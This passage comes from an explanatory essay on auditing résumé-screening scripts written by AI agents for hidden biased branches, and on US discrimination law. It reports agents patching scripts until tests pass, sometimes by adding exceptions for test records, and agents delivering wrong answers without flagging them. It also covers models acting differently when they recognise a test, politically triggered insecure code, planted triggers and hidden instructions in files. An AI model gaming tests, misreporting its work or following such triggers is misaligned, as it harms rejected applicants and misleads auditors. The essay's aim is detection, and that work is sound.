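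The formal definitions leave out intent because it is hard to establish. For example, an iPhone update that disabled phones after unauthorised repairs looked deliberate at first but turned out to be a software fault.

Their basic definition concerns a program *S* with a parameter *p*, such as the brand of cartridge, and an input *i*, such as the document to print. The program is *clean* if

*S*(*p*)(*i*) = *S*(*p′*)(*i*) for all parameters of interest *p* and *p′* and every standard input *i*.

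If the parameter is a protected attribute and the input *x* is the rest of the record, this becomes the fairness equation behind paired tests, except that it only has to hold for every standard *x*.

The restriction to standard inputs is sensible because it leaves room for legitimate new features. Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues (2018), in *Facets of Software Doping*, imagine a manufacturer that invents a more efficient file format which requires a new type of cartridge. Its printer treats cartridges differently when it receives such a file, but it still prints every standard document with every compatible cartridge. They think this printer should count as clean.

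The same allowance makes the definition too weak for an audit. If the standard inputs are the auditor's own test records, any behaviour on other records counts as clean by default, and the accountant script passes. D'Argenio and colleagues found the same flaw, since emissions software that works properly only under test conditions trivially satisfies the definition.

*Robust cleanness* extends the requirement to inputs that are close to a standard one. It relies on a *contract*, which specifies the standard inputs, a way of measuring the distance between two inputs or two outputs, and two tolerances, κ(in) and κ(out). Leaving the parameters aside, a program that always gives the same output for the same input is robustly clean if

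distance(*i*, *i′*) ≤ κ(in) implies distance(*S*(*i*), *S*(*i′*)) ≤ κ(out),

for every standard input *i* and every other input *i′*.

D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate this with a toy engine. Its throttle setting, *t*, goes up to 2, but the official test covers settings only up to 1. With honest software, the engine emits *t*/2 at every setting, while with doped software it emits *t*/2 in the test range and *t*²/2 above it. The contract sets κ(in) to 2, to cover every possible setting, and κ(out) to 1. The honest engine never emits more than 1, so its outputs never differ by more than that. The doped engine emits almost nothing at the lowest setting and 2 at full throttle, so it breaks the contract.

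Robust cleanness can expose even branch A, which no name swap can expose, if the contract is suitable. A readable résumé is a standard input. If the contract treats a scan of the same résumé as close to it, the drop from a good score to a rejection is larger than the contract allows.

Whether a contract catches branch C depends on the chosen tolerances. The test résumés have graduation dates from 2010 onwards, and the branch applies to dates up to 1989, at least 21 years earlier. If the input tolerance is five years, the contract doesn't cover branch C, which therefore counts as clean. If it is 25 years, the contract covers some of the affected dates, and an output tolerance below 10 points exposes the deduction. A contract can also flag a legitimate rule. If the job really requires five years of experience, the script has to treat applicants just below and just above that threshold differently.

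### Applying the theory to people

Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, adapt the theory to systems that evaluate people. They drop the set of standard inputs, because nobody knows what would make an applicant "standard", and start from the actual applicants instead. They call a system *P* *func-fair* for a set of applicants if, for every applicant *i* in the set and every possible record *i′*,

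distance(*P*(*i*), *P*(*i′*)) ≤ *h*(distance(*i*, *i′*)).

The function *h* sets the largest acceptable difference in results for two records a given distance apart. The simplest choice is a fixed multiple of that distance, but other forms can, for example, allow a small local jump without allowing results to keep rising at that rate.

Starting from actual applicants helps when the auditor does not know which records will cause trouble, because a file format the auditor never thought of enters the comparison as soon as one applicant uses it. The second record in each comparison can still be invented. Biewer and colleagues argue against comparing applicants only with each other, because detecting unfair treatment would then depend on whether a suitable counterpart happened to apply.

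In a hypothetical example of the method, a university scores PhD applicants on their previous university's ranking, their grades and a test. For each applicant, a monitoring program searches for an invented record that is similar but gets a very different score. It flags three of the 4,096 applicants. One of them, Alexa, scores too low to be considered, but an invented applicant from the university ranked immediately below hers would score high enough. An employee investigates and finds that most of the students at Alexa's university are people of colour.

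The scoring program never reads anyone's race, so swapping the race in a record would not change the score. Comparing similar records does reveal the proxy. But the example is invented, and it works only because the employee finds out who attends the university. The monitor cannot identify a disadvantaged group from the scores alone.

The monitor can prove that a system breaks its contract but not that it complies, because the search ends after a set time and may miss a violation. Biewer and colleagues call choosing a suitable contract an open research problem. For job applications, somebody would have to decide how different a scan is from a text file, or one university from another, and a poor choice could produce false alarms or hide a real violation.

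### Verdicts on six cases

Three more cases help test these definitions. In the first, the script rejects files in a discontinued format, as the recruiter's published instructions say it will. In the second, the script crashes on one file format, and the system running it records each crash as a rejection. In the third, the script applies a nationality penalty except when it runs in a folder reserved for tests.

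The table shows whether each method would identify the problem when an auditor applies it to production data. The last column assumes a contract that treats the same information in two file formats as close together and covers a wide enough range of dates.

| Case | Swapped pairs (*V*) | Group gap (*G*) | Ferrara's test | Func-fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A: unreadable scans | No | If one group sends more scans | Not if the criterion is matching pairs | Yes |
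| Branch B: nationality penalty | With nationality swaps | If the groups are nationalities | Yes, on the formula alone | Yes |
| Branch C: old graduation dates | Not with name swaps | If the groups are ages | Not with name swaps | Yes |
| Published rule on an old format | No | If one group uses it more | No, because it is declared | Yes, unless the contract allows the rule |
| Crash on one format | No | If one group uses it more | Not if the criterion is matching pairs | Yes |
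| Penalty outside the test folder | With nationality swaps | If the groups are nationalities | Yes | Yes, if the monitor runs outside the test folder |

Branch B is an audit-dependent guarded bias if the tolerance is below 3%. It satisfies Ferrara's formula, but calling it a "defeat device" would be misleading because its guard does not identify a test.

Branch A is an audit-dependent proxy if it pushes the gap between groups above the tolerance. If both groups send the same share of scans, the branch is a serious fault that the audit missed, but it does not favour either group. The crash should be judged the same way, because an unhandled error harms an applicant as much as a written condition does.

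Branch C is a proxy branch if the audit swaps names, but an ordinary age penalty if it swaps graduation dates. The original auditor could have caught the penalty by changing one graduation date in each pair to 1985, since all 200 pairs would then have differed by 10 points.

The published format rule is not a defeat device, because the recruiter disclosed it. It can still be audit-dependent and unfair if one group uses the old format more often. The recruiter should have to explain why the script cannot read those files. The rule is less harmful than branch A in one respect, because applicants who read the instructions can convert their files.

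The script with the test folder is the only clear defeat device of the six. Its guard does not depend on the applicant, so the same résumé can get one score in the test folder and another outside it. More varied test records would not reveal the penalty if the auditor kept running them in that folder. To apply the basic definition of a clean program with the folder as the parameter, the auditor can run the same records inside and outside the test folder and compare the scores. Many legitimate scripts also look for a test folder, for example to avoid emailing real applicants during a trial, and if the scores match in both places, there is no defeat device.

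## How biased branches arise by accident

An agent can write all three unwanted branches in the accountant script without meaning to harm anyone. Real applications are untidy, so a script has to handle files that don't fit the expected pattern. The simplest code sets a value to zero, skips the file or deducts points, and any of these can become a proxy branch.

The mechanisms below are plausible in any script that processes job applications. Researchers have measured the effects of some of them in other kinds of data processing, but no one has measured how often agents write them into screening scripts.

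### Files that the parser cannot read

```
text = read_text(file)
years_of_experience = years found in text, or 0 if there are none
```

Branch A depends on a line that stores a zero both when the applicant has never worked and when the script could not read the file. Later code cannot distinguish the two cases. If the script stored "unknown" for an unreadable file instead, it could set the file aside for a person to read.

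Scans, photographs of documents and password-protected files all trigger the fault. Two-column pages can too, because some parsers read straight across and join a job title from one column to a date from the other. Applicants who own a phone but no computer, or whose certificates exist only on paper, probably send more of these files. Synthetic pairs seldom include such files, because a language model usually writes the test résumés as plain text.

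Layout can change a result even when software reads every word. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) ranked résumés with embedding models, which turn texts into numbers so that each résumé can be compared with the job posting. They then replaced the line breaks in each résumé with spaces. With one model, this change alone pushed 72.76% of the top five résumés out of the top five. Averaged over four models and several shortlist sizes, the figure was about 28% for résumés that a language model had generated and 15% for résumés from a public collection. These models rank text directly, so the percentages do not apply to a script's parser, but they show that formatting can affect generated résumés quite differently from real ones.

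### Fields that exist only in some formats

```
if the file has a field called "nationality":
    if nationality is not on the list: score = score - 10
```

Branch B could begin with a reasonable guess. The agent opens a file made from a template that has a box for nationality, and infers from it whether the applicant may work in the country. It then writes a list of nationalities that need no permit. The rule is wrong for a foreign citizen with permanent residence, and it affects only people who used that template.

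Other templates have boxes for date of birth, marital status or military service. Bui and colleagues found that models kept most protected attributes when they chose fields for a statistical model, so an agent that finds such a box may well use it. An auditor's American-style résumés will not have these boxes, so the guard stays false and the branch it controls does not run.

A missing field can also lower an applicant's score. If the employer's own form asks for a professional membership number and the script adds points for having one, members who apply through an agency don't get those points because their applications lack the field. Whether this harms a particular group depends on who uses the agency.

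### Dates

A cut-off year such as the one in branch C may start as a check for typing errors, or as a guess that old qualifications are out of date. Two-digit years can create a cut-off that appears nowhere in the code:

```
birth_year = read_two_digit_year(text)       # "65" becomes 2065
if birth_year is in the future: reject the file as invalid
```

Agents often use Python for this work, and its standard date parser reads the two-digit years 69 to 99 as 1969 to 1999 and 00 to 68 as 2000 to 2068. The script above therefore rejects everyone born in 1968 or earlier who wrote the year with two digits. Those applicants are at least 57 in 2026. A pair with four-digit years doesn't trigger the fault, and neither does a pair of thirty-year-olds.

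Other calendars cause a similar failure. The year 2558 in the Thai calendar is 2015 in the Western one, and the Iranian year 1394 began in March 2015. A script that accepts graduation years only from 1950 to 2026 will treat both as mistakes. An auditor who gives a test résumé a Thai or Iranian name but leaves the dates in Western form will not detect this failure.

Month names can cause errors that are harder to notice, because the script loses only part of the record and the applicant's experience comes out low but not zero. Suppose the script recognizes only full English month names and is given a German résumé. It will recognize April, August, September and November, which are spelled the same in both languages, but not the other eight months. If it needs both a start and an end month to count a job, and the months are evenly spread, it will count about one job in nine.

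The missing jobs may then set off another rule:

```
if more than 12 months lie between two jobs: score = score - 5
```

A model may add this rule because employers are known to dislike career gaps. The rule penalises people who stopped work to raise children, most of whom are women, as well as people who were ill or cared for a relative. It also penalises the German applicant, because the jobs the code failed to read look like gaps. Most synthetic résumés probably show continuous employment. Adding the same gap to both résumés in a pair would not expose the rule, because both would receive the same penalty.

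An agent can also choose the wrong date. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a clinical analysis that selects patients by visit date when it should use diagnosis date. The query still runs normally and returns an answer. A screening script could make a similar mistake by reading the date on a replacement diploma as the graduation date, which would make an experienced refugee look like a new graduate.

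### Lists of known universities and employers

```
rank = look up university in known_universities
if there is no rank: score = score - 10
```

An agent asked to reward good qualifications may write a list of universities from memory. The list will probably favour institutions that appear often in English text. Anyone from a small, foreign or recently renamed university loses 10 points, and so does a graduate of a listed university who writes its name differently, such as "Universität Wien" instead of "University of Vienna". A list of known employers has the same effect on people who worked for small firms or abroad.

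A synthetic pair won't reveal the penalty if the auditor gives both applicants well-known universities or the same obscure one. To detect it, the auditor would have to compare graduates of different universities and know which groups attend them.

The script may instead combine the applications with a table of universities and keep only the matches, which programmers call an inner join. This drops unmatched applicants from the results. In *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines*, Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter describe this risk in a medical program that joins patients' details to their clinical histories. If many patients of one age and race have no matching history, that group shrinks in the joined data.

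A filter that never mentions a protected attribute can still change the mix of groups in the data. Grafberger, Guha and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *mlinspect* with a table of four people, two aged 60 and two aged 20. A line of code that keeps only people in one postcode removes one of the 20-year-olds, which changes the age split from 50/50 to about 67/33. In their larger demonstration, a filter on county changes the racial mix because county and race are correlated in the data, and adding one more county to the filter corrects it. Both examples are constructed, so they show how this can happen but not how common it is.

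### Incomplete records

```
applicants = applicants with no empty fields
```

Programmers often remove every record that has a blank field, which takes one short command in the usual Python library for tables. The more fields there are, the more records the command removes. Suppose a form has ten fields, and each is blank for 2% of one group and 4% of another, independently of the rest. The command removes about 18% of the first group and 34% of the second. Some of the blanks may be in fields irrelevant to the job, such as a middle name.

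Some evidence suggests that missing values are unevenly distributed between groups. *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, by Guha, Khan and colleagues, examined five data sets on income, credit and health. Values were missing more often in the disadvantaged group in four of the six comparisons by sex, race or age. Outliers and apparently wrong labels showed no such pattern, but the researchers warn that the tools for finding those errors may work less well on minority groups, whereas missing values are easy to recognise.

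Studies disagree about whether dropping incomplete rows makes decisions less fair. *Fair Preprocessing* (2021) examined 37 programs for training statistical models. Incomplete rows made up 7.4% of its census data and 20.2% of its Titanic passenger data. Two of the Titanic programs dropped these rows and became more biased, while two that filled the blanks with typical values did better. But in data on criminal defendants, filtering made almost no difference to fairness.

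Guha and colleagues got a less favourable result for filling in blanks. They compared it with dropping incomplete rows from the training data, across 108 combinations of data, model and method. On one measure, whether deserving people in each group are equally likely to be accepted, filling in blanks improved fairness in 15% of combinations and worsened it in 37%. On another, whether acceptances are equally reliable in each group, it improved fairness in 31% and worsened it in 22%. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) describes another study, of six data sets, which concluded that the rows with missing values were fairer than the rest.

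All this work concerns training data, where dropping a row removes one example, but a screening script that drops a row rejects an applicant. Guha and colleagues note that a real system can't discard incomplete records when it has to make a decision about each one. An agent's script can discard them, because a shortlist doesn't need an entry for every applicant. If one group leaves more fields blank, a command that drops incomplete rows rejects more of that group, so the evidence on missing values matters more here than the evidence on trained models.

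Synthetic records are usually complete because a generator fills every field. If the auditor blanks a field in both members of a pair, the script drops both. The auditor might not notice, since a test for score differences finds none.

### Names

```
first_name, last_name = split name at the spaces
if there are not exactly two parts: skip the file
```

People with only one name, as is common in Indonesia, fail this check. So do many Spanish speakers, who have two surnames. A stricter version that accepts only the letters A to Z also rejects O'Brien, Núñez and any name in Chinese, Arabic or Cyrillic script. The agent may have no evidence that the rule is wrong if the few names it has read all fit.

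This mechanism is a guarded bias and not a proxy, because a name swap can expose it. The swap works only if the auditor's list includes names that trigger the mechanism, and many lists don't. Seshadri and colleagues used 100 first names for each of four groups and gave everyone the surname Williams. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the first name, but it doesn't test how a script handles an unusual surname.

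One name fault can survive even a test with the right names:

```
key = name with everything except the letters a to z removed
if key has appeared before: skip the file as a duplicate
```

Every name written entirely in Chinese or Cyrillic characters produces the same empty key, so the script scores the first such applicant and skips the rest as duplicates. An auditor who submits one Chinese name at a time sees a normal score each time, because the fault appears only when a batch contains two or more of these applicants. This branch may be uncommon, at least when nobody asks for duplicates to be removed. In *Lost in the Pipeline* (2025), the language models never removed duplicates when they prepared data.

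Names can also lead to bias in trained models. Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter point out that a program that converts surnames into word vectors may have no vector for rare non-Western names, and so may be less accurate for people with those names.

### Writing rules from a few files

Human programmers make all of these mistakes, but an agent is more likely to make some of them because it writes the code after looking at only a small part of the folder. It may open five files, see that they are text documents with English dates, and write code for those, leaving every other file to a default branch. If it picked the five files at random, it would miss the scans about three times in four. But the first few files in a folder are not a random sample, and may all have arrived through the same website.

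*TabClean* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) turns this way of working into a system for cleaning tables. Language models use a small, hand-corrected sample to write a program of guarded repairs, which then runs on the whole table without further help from a model. In one example, the sample contains the times 730, 7:30 and 07:30 AM. The program converts all three to 07:30 and leaves unrecognised values unchanged.

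The system has two safeguards that an agent with a folder of résumés may lack. It enlarges the sample until the sample covers the columns that contain errors, and it records which columns still have too few examples. Its default is also harmless, because it leaves unfamiliar values unchanged. A screening script has to give every applicant a result, so its default is often a zero or a rejection.

A small sample is particularly poor evidence that something does not occur. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that takes this into account when it checks an agent's operations as the agent works. If an agent filters a table for "United States", RADAR blocks the filter when a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada". RADAR does not block it when the agent has seen only a preview of the column, because the missing value might be further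 down. An agent that writes a list of date formats after reading five files has likewise seen only a preview of the data.

The resulting errors often go unnoticed because the program still runs. Yan and colleagues found that DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own analysis, scored zero on 580 of 1,054 data-analysis tasks. In 405 of those cases, it delivered a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting a problem. In one case, an inner join dropped a whole year of data. With RADAR, which ran on the same 2026 model, the number of silent errors fell to 289. The most common kind was choosing the wrong data or the wrong scope, which is also how a screening script loses applicants. Its share of delivered answers fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%.

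Automatic checks work best on faults that affect many rows. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), an agent processed files with no column headings. The program treated the first row of data as the headings, and a later merge produced a table 260 times too large, with no error message. A simple rule flagging any table that grows more than fivefold caught the fault on a sample of 100 rows. No such rule would catch branch B, which affects 3% of the files and leaves the size of the table unchanged.

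Agents asked to repair errors in a table also miss many of them. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (2026) planted errors in data and tested how well several agent set-ups fixed them. It scored each set-up by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of changes that were correct with the share of errors repaired. The best set-up based on a language model scored 0.421. Another had the highest share of correct changes, 92.8%, but its F1 was no higher than 0.421, so it must have left more than half the errors in place. An agent working on a recruiter's folder also has no clean copy to compare with, and nobody tells it how many errors it has missed.

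### Repairing the script until the tests pass

Agents also change a script and rerun it until nothing fails, so the result depends on what counts as a failure.

This loop could produce Branch A. Suppose the agent's first version has no rule for empty text and crashes on the first scan. The agent sees that the script needed a number of years and got nothing, so it adds a line that supplies a zero. The script now processes all 10,000 files, which passes the agent's only test, whether the run finishes. But the added line also causes 500 rejections, which nobody will notice as they would have noticed the crash.

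Now suppose the agent also has the auditor's 200 pairs of plain-text résumés, each pair identical except for the name, and must make the script pass them. If a rule about names affected those résumés, a pair would fail and the agent would have to change the rule. Branches A and B cause no failures, so the agent has no reason to change them. The finished script passes all 200 pairs but still contains the bias in branches A and B, which those pairs can't reveal.

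Better tests help catch the bias in branch B, but the repair may be too narrow. Suppose the auditor adds test pairs that use the template with the nationality box and swap German for Turkish. The scores differ by 10 points, so the test fails. The agent could delete the penalty or add Turkish to the list of accepted nationalities. Either change would make the test pass, but only deleting the penalty would solve the problem. If 120 of the 300 files with the box give an unlisted nationality, and 20 of those applicants are Turkish, the other 100 would still lose 10 points after Turkish is added to the list.

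Pairs of scans receive matching scores, so they will not lead the agent to repair branch A. The loop needs a test that requires a scan and the text version of the same résumé to receive equal scores.

This is why an auditor should treat a script that passes after repair differently from one that passes tests the agent has never seen. Imagine 100 scripts, 50 of which penalise some nationalities, and tests that catch 40 of those 50. If the agents have not seen the tests, 60 scripts pass and 10 of them are biased, or one in six. If the agents can repair their scripts until they pass, all 100 pass. Suppose 24 of the 40 repairs delete the penalty and 16 only add the tested nationality to the list. Those 16 and the 10 that the tests missed are still biased, so 26 of the 100 passing scripts are biased, or about one in four.

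The repairs reduced the number of biased scripts from 50 to 26. If all 40 had deleted the penalty, only 10 biased scripts would remain, and a passing script would be less likely to be biased than one that had passed unseen tests. But because every script now passes, a pass no longer separates good scripts from bad ones, and the auditor's confidence has to rest on the quality of the repairs.

Designers of coding systems handle this risk differently. Wang, Su and colleagues let their agents revise a program against the corrected sample, but measure its quality on rows the agents have not seen. They also forbid guards that pick out particular rows. Rabbi and colleagues kept the tests from their Fairness Monitor Agent, but also studied a workflow that sends failed tests back to the agent writing the code.

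An auditor who receives a repaired script can ask for the earlier versions and look at what changed after each failure. Deleting the nationality penalty and adding one country to its list both make a failed test pass, but the auditor can tell which repair the agent made by comparing the code from before and after the repair.

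## Branches written on purpose and how intent is judged

Someone can also put an unfair branch in a script deliberately. It might be the employer who asked for the script, a vendor who supplied it, an outsider who tampered with the model or the files it reads, or the agent itself. The clearest public case concerns an employer. Most of the evidence on the other three comes from related problems rather than screening scripts.

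### An age rule in tutoring software

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US laws against discrimination at work. In May 2022 it sued three companies, operating as iTutorGroup, that hired thousands of tutors in the US each year to teach English to students in China. The EEOC (2022) alleged that in 2020 the companies had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. It said the software had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age.

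The alleged rule amounts to two lines:

```
if sex is female and age is 55 or more: reject
if sex is male and age is 60 or more: reject
```

Karasik, Maatman and Schaller call the outcome the EEOC's first settlement over bias in AI software. But any screening script could contain such a rule. As the law firm Seyfarth Shaw points out in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), software that already has an applicant's birth date can apply it without AI.

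According to a widely repeated account, one applicant exposed the rule by applying twice. The EEOC's press releases omit this, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports in its case summary, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, that a woman over 55 applied with her real birth date and got an automatic rejection, then applied with a later birth date and got an interview. HR Dive, a trade news site, attributes the story to the EEOC's complaint and adds that she reapplied about a day later with otherwise identical information. The account is therefore an allegation that no court tested.

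In effect, she ran a synthetic swap on her own birth date, and one pair was enough to expose the rule. The accountant audit would have missed it, because the people its résumés describe are younger than both age cutoffs. Swapping the name on a 57-year-old's résumé would also miss it, because the birth date and sex field would stay the same. Changing the sex field would expose the rule only for ages 55 to 59, where it rejects women and accepts men.

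In September 2023 the EEOC (2023) announced that iTutorGroup would pay $365,000 to applicants whom the software had rejected because of age. The companies had stopped hiring tutors in the US, but if they start again they must notify and interview those applicants. The proposed *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2023) forbids them to screen applicants by age or to ask for a birth date before making a job offer. A script can also estimate age from a graduation date, as branch C does, so a ban on asking for birth dates would not have been enough by itself.

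In the same document, the companies deny every allegation and admit no wrongdoing. They also dispute that the tutors were employees, whom the age discrimination law protects, rather than independent contractors, whom it does not. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the parties planned to gather evidence on that question first and on the software's rejections later. They settled before the second stage, so the lawsuit never established who wrote the rule or why.

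### Vendors, outsiders and agents

The best-known lawsuit against a vendor of screening software is the one against Workday. As Seyfarth Shaw describes it, the plaintiff claims that Workday's algorithms are more likely to reject members of certain groups. The plaintiff does not allege that anyone wrote a rule to exclude those groups, and because the claim is about results, it could succeed or fail without anyone finding such a rule.

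A vendor could also give the auditor one program and the customer another, which requires no branch. Ferrara cites a chatbot example from April 2025, when Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a public leaderboard. That version briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different one to the public. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted the submission policy the way LMArena expected, which leaves open whether Meta meant to mislead anyone.

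Research on planted triggers has shown that an outsider can make a code-writing model produce harmful code when a particular cue appears. An outsider might also hide instructions in an application file that the agent opens. Both attacks are reasons to control who can alter the model and what the agent treats as an instruction, but there is no well-known case of either producing a biased screening script.

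Ferrara argues that some models have learned in training to behave differently when they recognise a test, without anyone arranging it. His examples concern the models' own answers and actions, not screening scripts. "On purpose" is also harder to define for an agent. An auditor can check whether the agent recorded an aim in its log and whether the code pursues it, but the two may not match. In Sun and colleagues' study, for example, a model warned against unfairness and then gave men an extra point.

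### A model whose code changed with the prompt

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that an irrelevant cue can change the code a model writes, though it concerns security flaws rather than bias in screening. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, and ran it directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

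The experiment used 50 coding tasks in 10 areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The tasks stayed the same across different versions of the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The basic version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a client, a place or both, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The model answered each task five times under each of the 121 variants, giving 30,250 responses.

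A second language model rated the security of each response. CrowdStrike compared the model's ratings with a person's on 85 responses and found that the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

With no added words in the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained vulnerable code. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, or 68 of 250 responses. That is a relative increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. The company appears to have highlighted the largest increase among many variants, so chance may have inflated it. However, CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Chance is less likely to explain a pattern that follows the Chinese government's known sensitivities.

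In a follow-up test, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community group. The model built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws each time. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, though much milder ones.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with negative traits, and that this association then affected its code. If so, the insecure code was an unintended side effect of deliberate political training.

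The condition in this study, a mention of Tibet, is in the prompt and not in the finished program, so an auditor who read the program could find the flaw but not its cause. CrowdStrike did not test whether the same thing happens with screening rules. If it does, an auditor who orders a sample script with a neutral prompt may receive a better script than the employer did. The auditor should therefore examine the script the employer actually uses. CrowdStrike similarly advises companies to test a coding agent in its intended environment rather than rely on general benchmarks.

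### Reading intent from the code

Whoever planted a branch may not admit it, so an auditor may have to look for signs of intent in the code. A condition that limits the branch to a few cases is suspicious when it has no purpose related to the job. An accountant's choice of template isn't evidence of their skill, so a nationality penalty that runs for only one template needs an explanation.

A guard that matches features of the test is stronger evidence of intent. Ferrara classifies triggers by the signal they respond to, and one category is metadata, or signals outside the content. Suppose a script checks which account submitted a file and cancels the nationality penalty for the auditor's account. The account has no bearing on an applicant's fitness for the job, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the exception.

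Branch A, which defaults to zero for unreadable files, looks much more like an accident. Someone who wanted to exclude a particular group would have little reason to choose a rule that also rejects many people from the other group.

The record of instructions can help show intent when the code alone is ambiguous. If the recruiter typed "leave out anyone over 55", the origin of an age rule is obvious. A request for "recent graduates with plenty of energy" is harder to judge, because the agent might turn it into branch C without the recruiter realising. The auditor should also ask for the system prompt, since a vendor may have put instructions there that the recruiter never saw.

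Generated code, by contrast, contains arbitrary conditions that nobody chose. In Rabbi and colleagues' study, a model wrote code that rejected transgender journalism graduates, though nobody had asked for that. If a programmer had written that condition, it would be reasonable to ask what they were thinking. But a model can write it because of associations in its training data, and the person who requested the program may never read the code.

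Models write arbitrary conditions even when nobody intends a bias, which makes a narrow guard much weaker evidence of intent. A guard that matches the details of the audit is stronger evidence, because arbitrary conditions should rarely match those details by coincidence. Suppose that somebody biased 10 of 1,000 scripts on purpose. All 10 contain a narrow guard with no purpose related to the job, but so do 99 of the other 990. If the auditor finds such a guard, the chance that the script was biased on purpose is 10 in 109, or about 9%. Now suppose that 5 of the 10 deliberate scripts cancel a penalty for the auditor's account, and only 1 of the other 990 does. If the auditor finds that exception, the chance is 5 in 6. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

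A script can detect a test even though no person asked it to. For example, an agent that repairs its script until the auditor's tests pass might add an exception for the test records. The auditor can therefore tell from the code that a branch depends on the test, but still needs the agent's log to find out where the branch came from.

The auditor can also have the agent write the script many more times. Suppose the nationality penalty appears in 40 of 50 scripts written from the employer's recorded instructions, but in only 2 of 50 written from a plain request to shortlist accountants. Then something in the instructions is producing the penalty. The employer may not have foreseen it, but would have to explain the wording. If the penalty is equally common in both sets, it more likely comes from the model or the files.

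People's actions after the audit are also evidence of intent. Suppose the auditor tells the employer that branch A mostly affects one ethnic group, and the employer leaves the branch in place. Even if the agent wrote it by accident, the employer has now chosen to keep it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In US law, intent affects what kind of claim an applicant can bring. The law firm Benesch defines *disparate treatment* as harm to someone because of a protected characteristic, and *disparate impact* as unintended harm to a protected group from a policy that seems neutral. The firm's example of disparate impact is *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a prison's minimum height and weight requirements because of their effect on women.

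The iTutorGroup case was about disparate treatment. Sullivan & Cromwell quote the complaint's allegation that the software program "intentionally discriminated against older applicants". Branch A would lead to a disparate impact claim, and so would branch C unless someone could show that its author chose the date to exclude older people. Branch B is closer to disparate treatment because it openly uses nationality. But US law distinguishes citizenship from national origin, and a court would have to decide which one the nationality field records.

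The distinction matters more now because the EEOC has stopped pursuing impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from them. That September, according to Seyfarth Shaw, the EEOC told its field offices to close all investigations of impact charges by the end of the month. People whose charges rested only on impact were to receive notices allowing them to sue on their own. According to *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability* from Workforce Bulletin, charges that also alleged disparate treatment were likely to stay open. The agency has also cut the jobs of many statisticians and labour economists, who are essential for proving that a neutral rule has unequal effects.

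In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. It argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will base decisions on race to avoid that liability. Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* summarises the opinion as saying that impact claims should be used to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. An employer could defend a practice by showing that it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The claimant would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and name an alternative that works equally well for the employer.

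Causation would be fairly easy to prove for branch A, because anyone with the applications can run the script with and without that branch. Purpose would be harder to argue. The employer could say that skipping unreadable files is convenient, and the applicant could reply that it is arbitrary to treat an unreadable file as proof of no experience. They might also disagree about the alternative, since having a person read 500 scans costs money.

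The opinion does not change the statute. National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026) explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC, and that private plaintiffs and many state agencies can still bring impact claims. The position could soon change again. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a disparate impact case is heading to the Supreme Court. The EEOC has also proposed withdrawing its guidelines on hiring practices, which contain the four-fifths rule. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

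It is less certain how actively the EEOC would now pursue a deliberately discriminatory rule in hiring software. Seyfarth Shaw expect any charge of intentional discrimination that mentions hiring technology to get priority. The EEOC's enforcement plan, released in June 2026, also puts disparate treatment ahead of disparate impact. But Littler Mendelson's *Littler's Annual Report On EEOC Developments* (2026) lists four priorities from the plan, which concern diversity programmes, bias against American workers, single-sex spaces and religion.

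Critics of the Justice Department's opinion say that requiring intent will leave much discrimination unchecked. Stacey Young, a former civil rights lawyer at the department, argues in Black Enterprise's *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* (2026) that discriminatory outcomes do not always come from explicit hostility. Scripts written by agents strengthen her argument, because if nobody asked for a branch or read it, there may be no intent to find, however many people it rejects. Requiring intent would also give employers a reason not to open the code, because an employer who knows about a harmful branch and keeps it is easier to accuse.

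### The rejected applicant

The accountant whose scan scores zero loses the same chance of a job whether the branch came from an agent's careless default or from a recruiter who wanted fewer people like her. She probably can't tell which it was, because she receives only a rejection. The iTutorGroup applicant could test her suspicion by changing the birth date on the form, but someone rejected over a scan would have little reason to suspect the file format.

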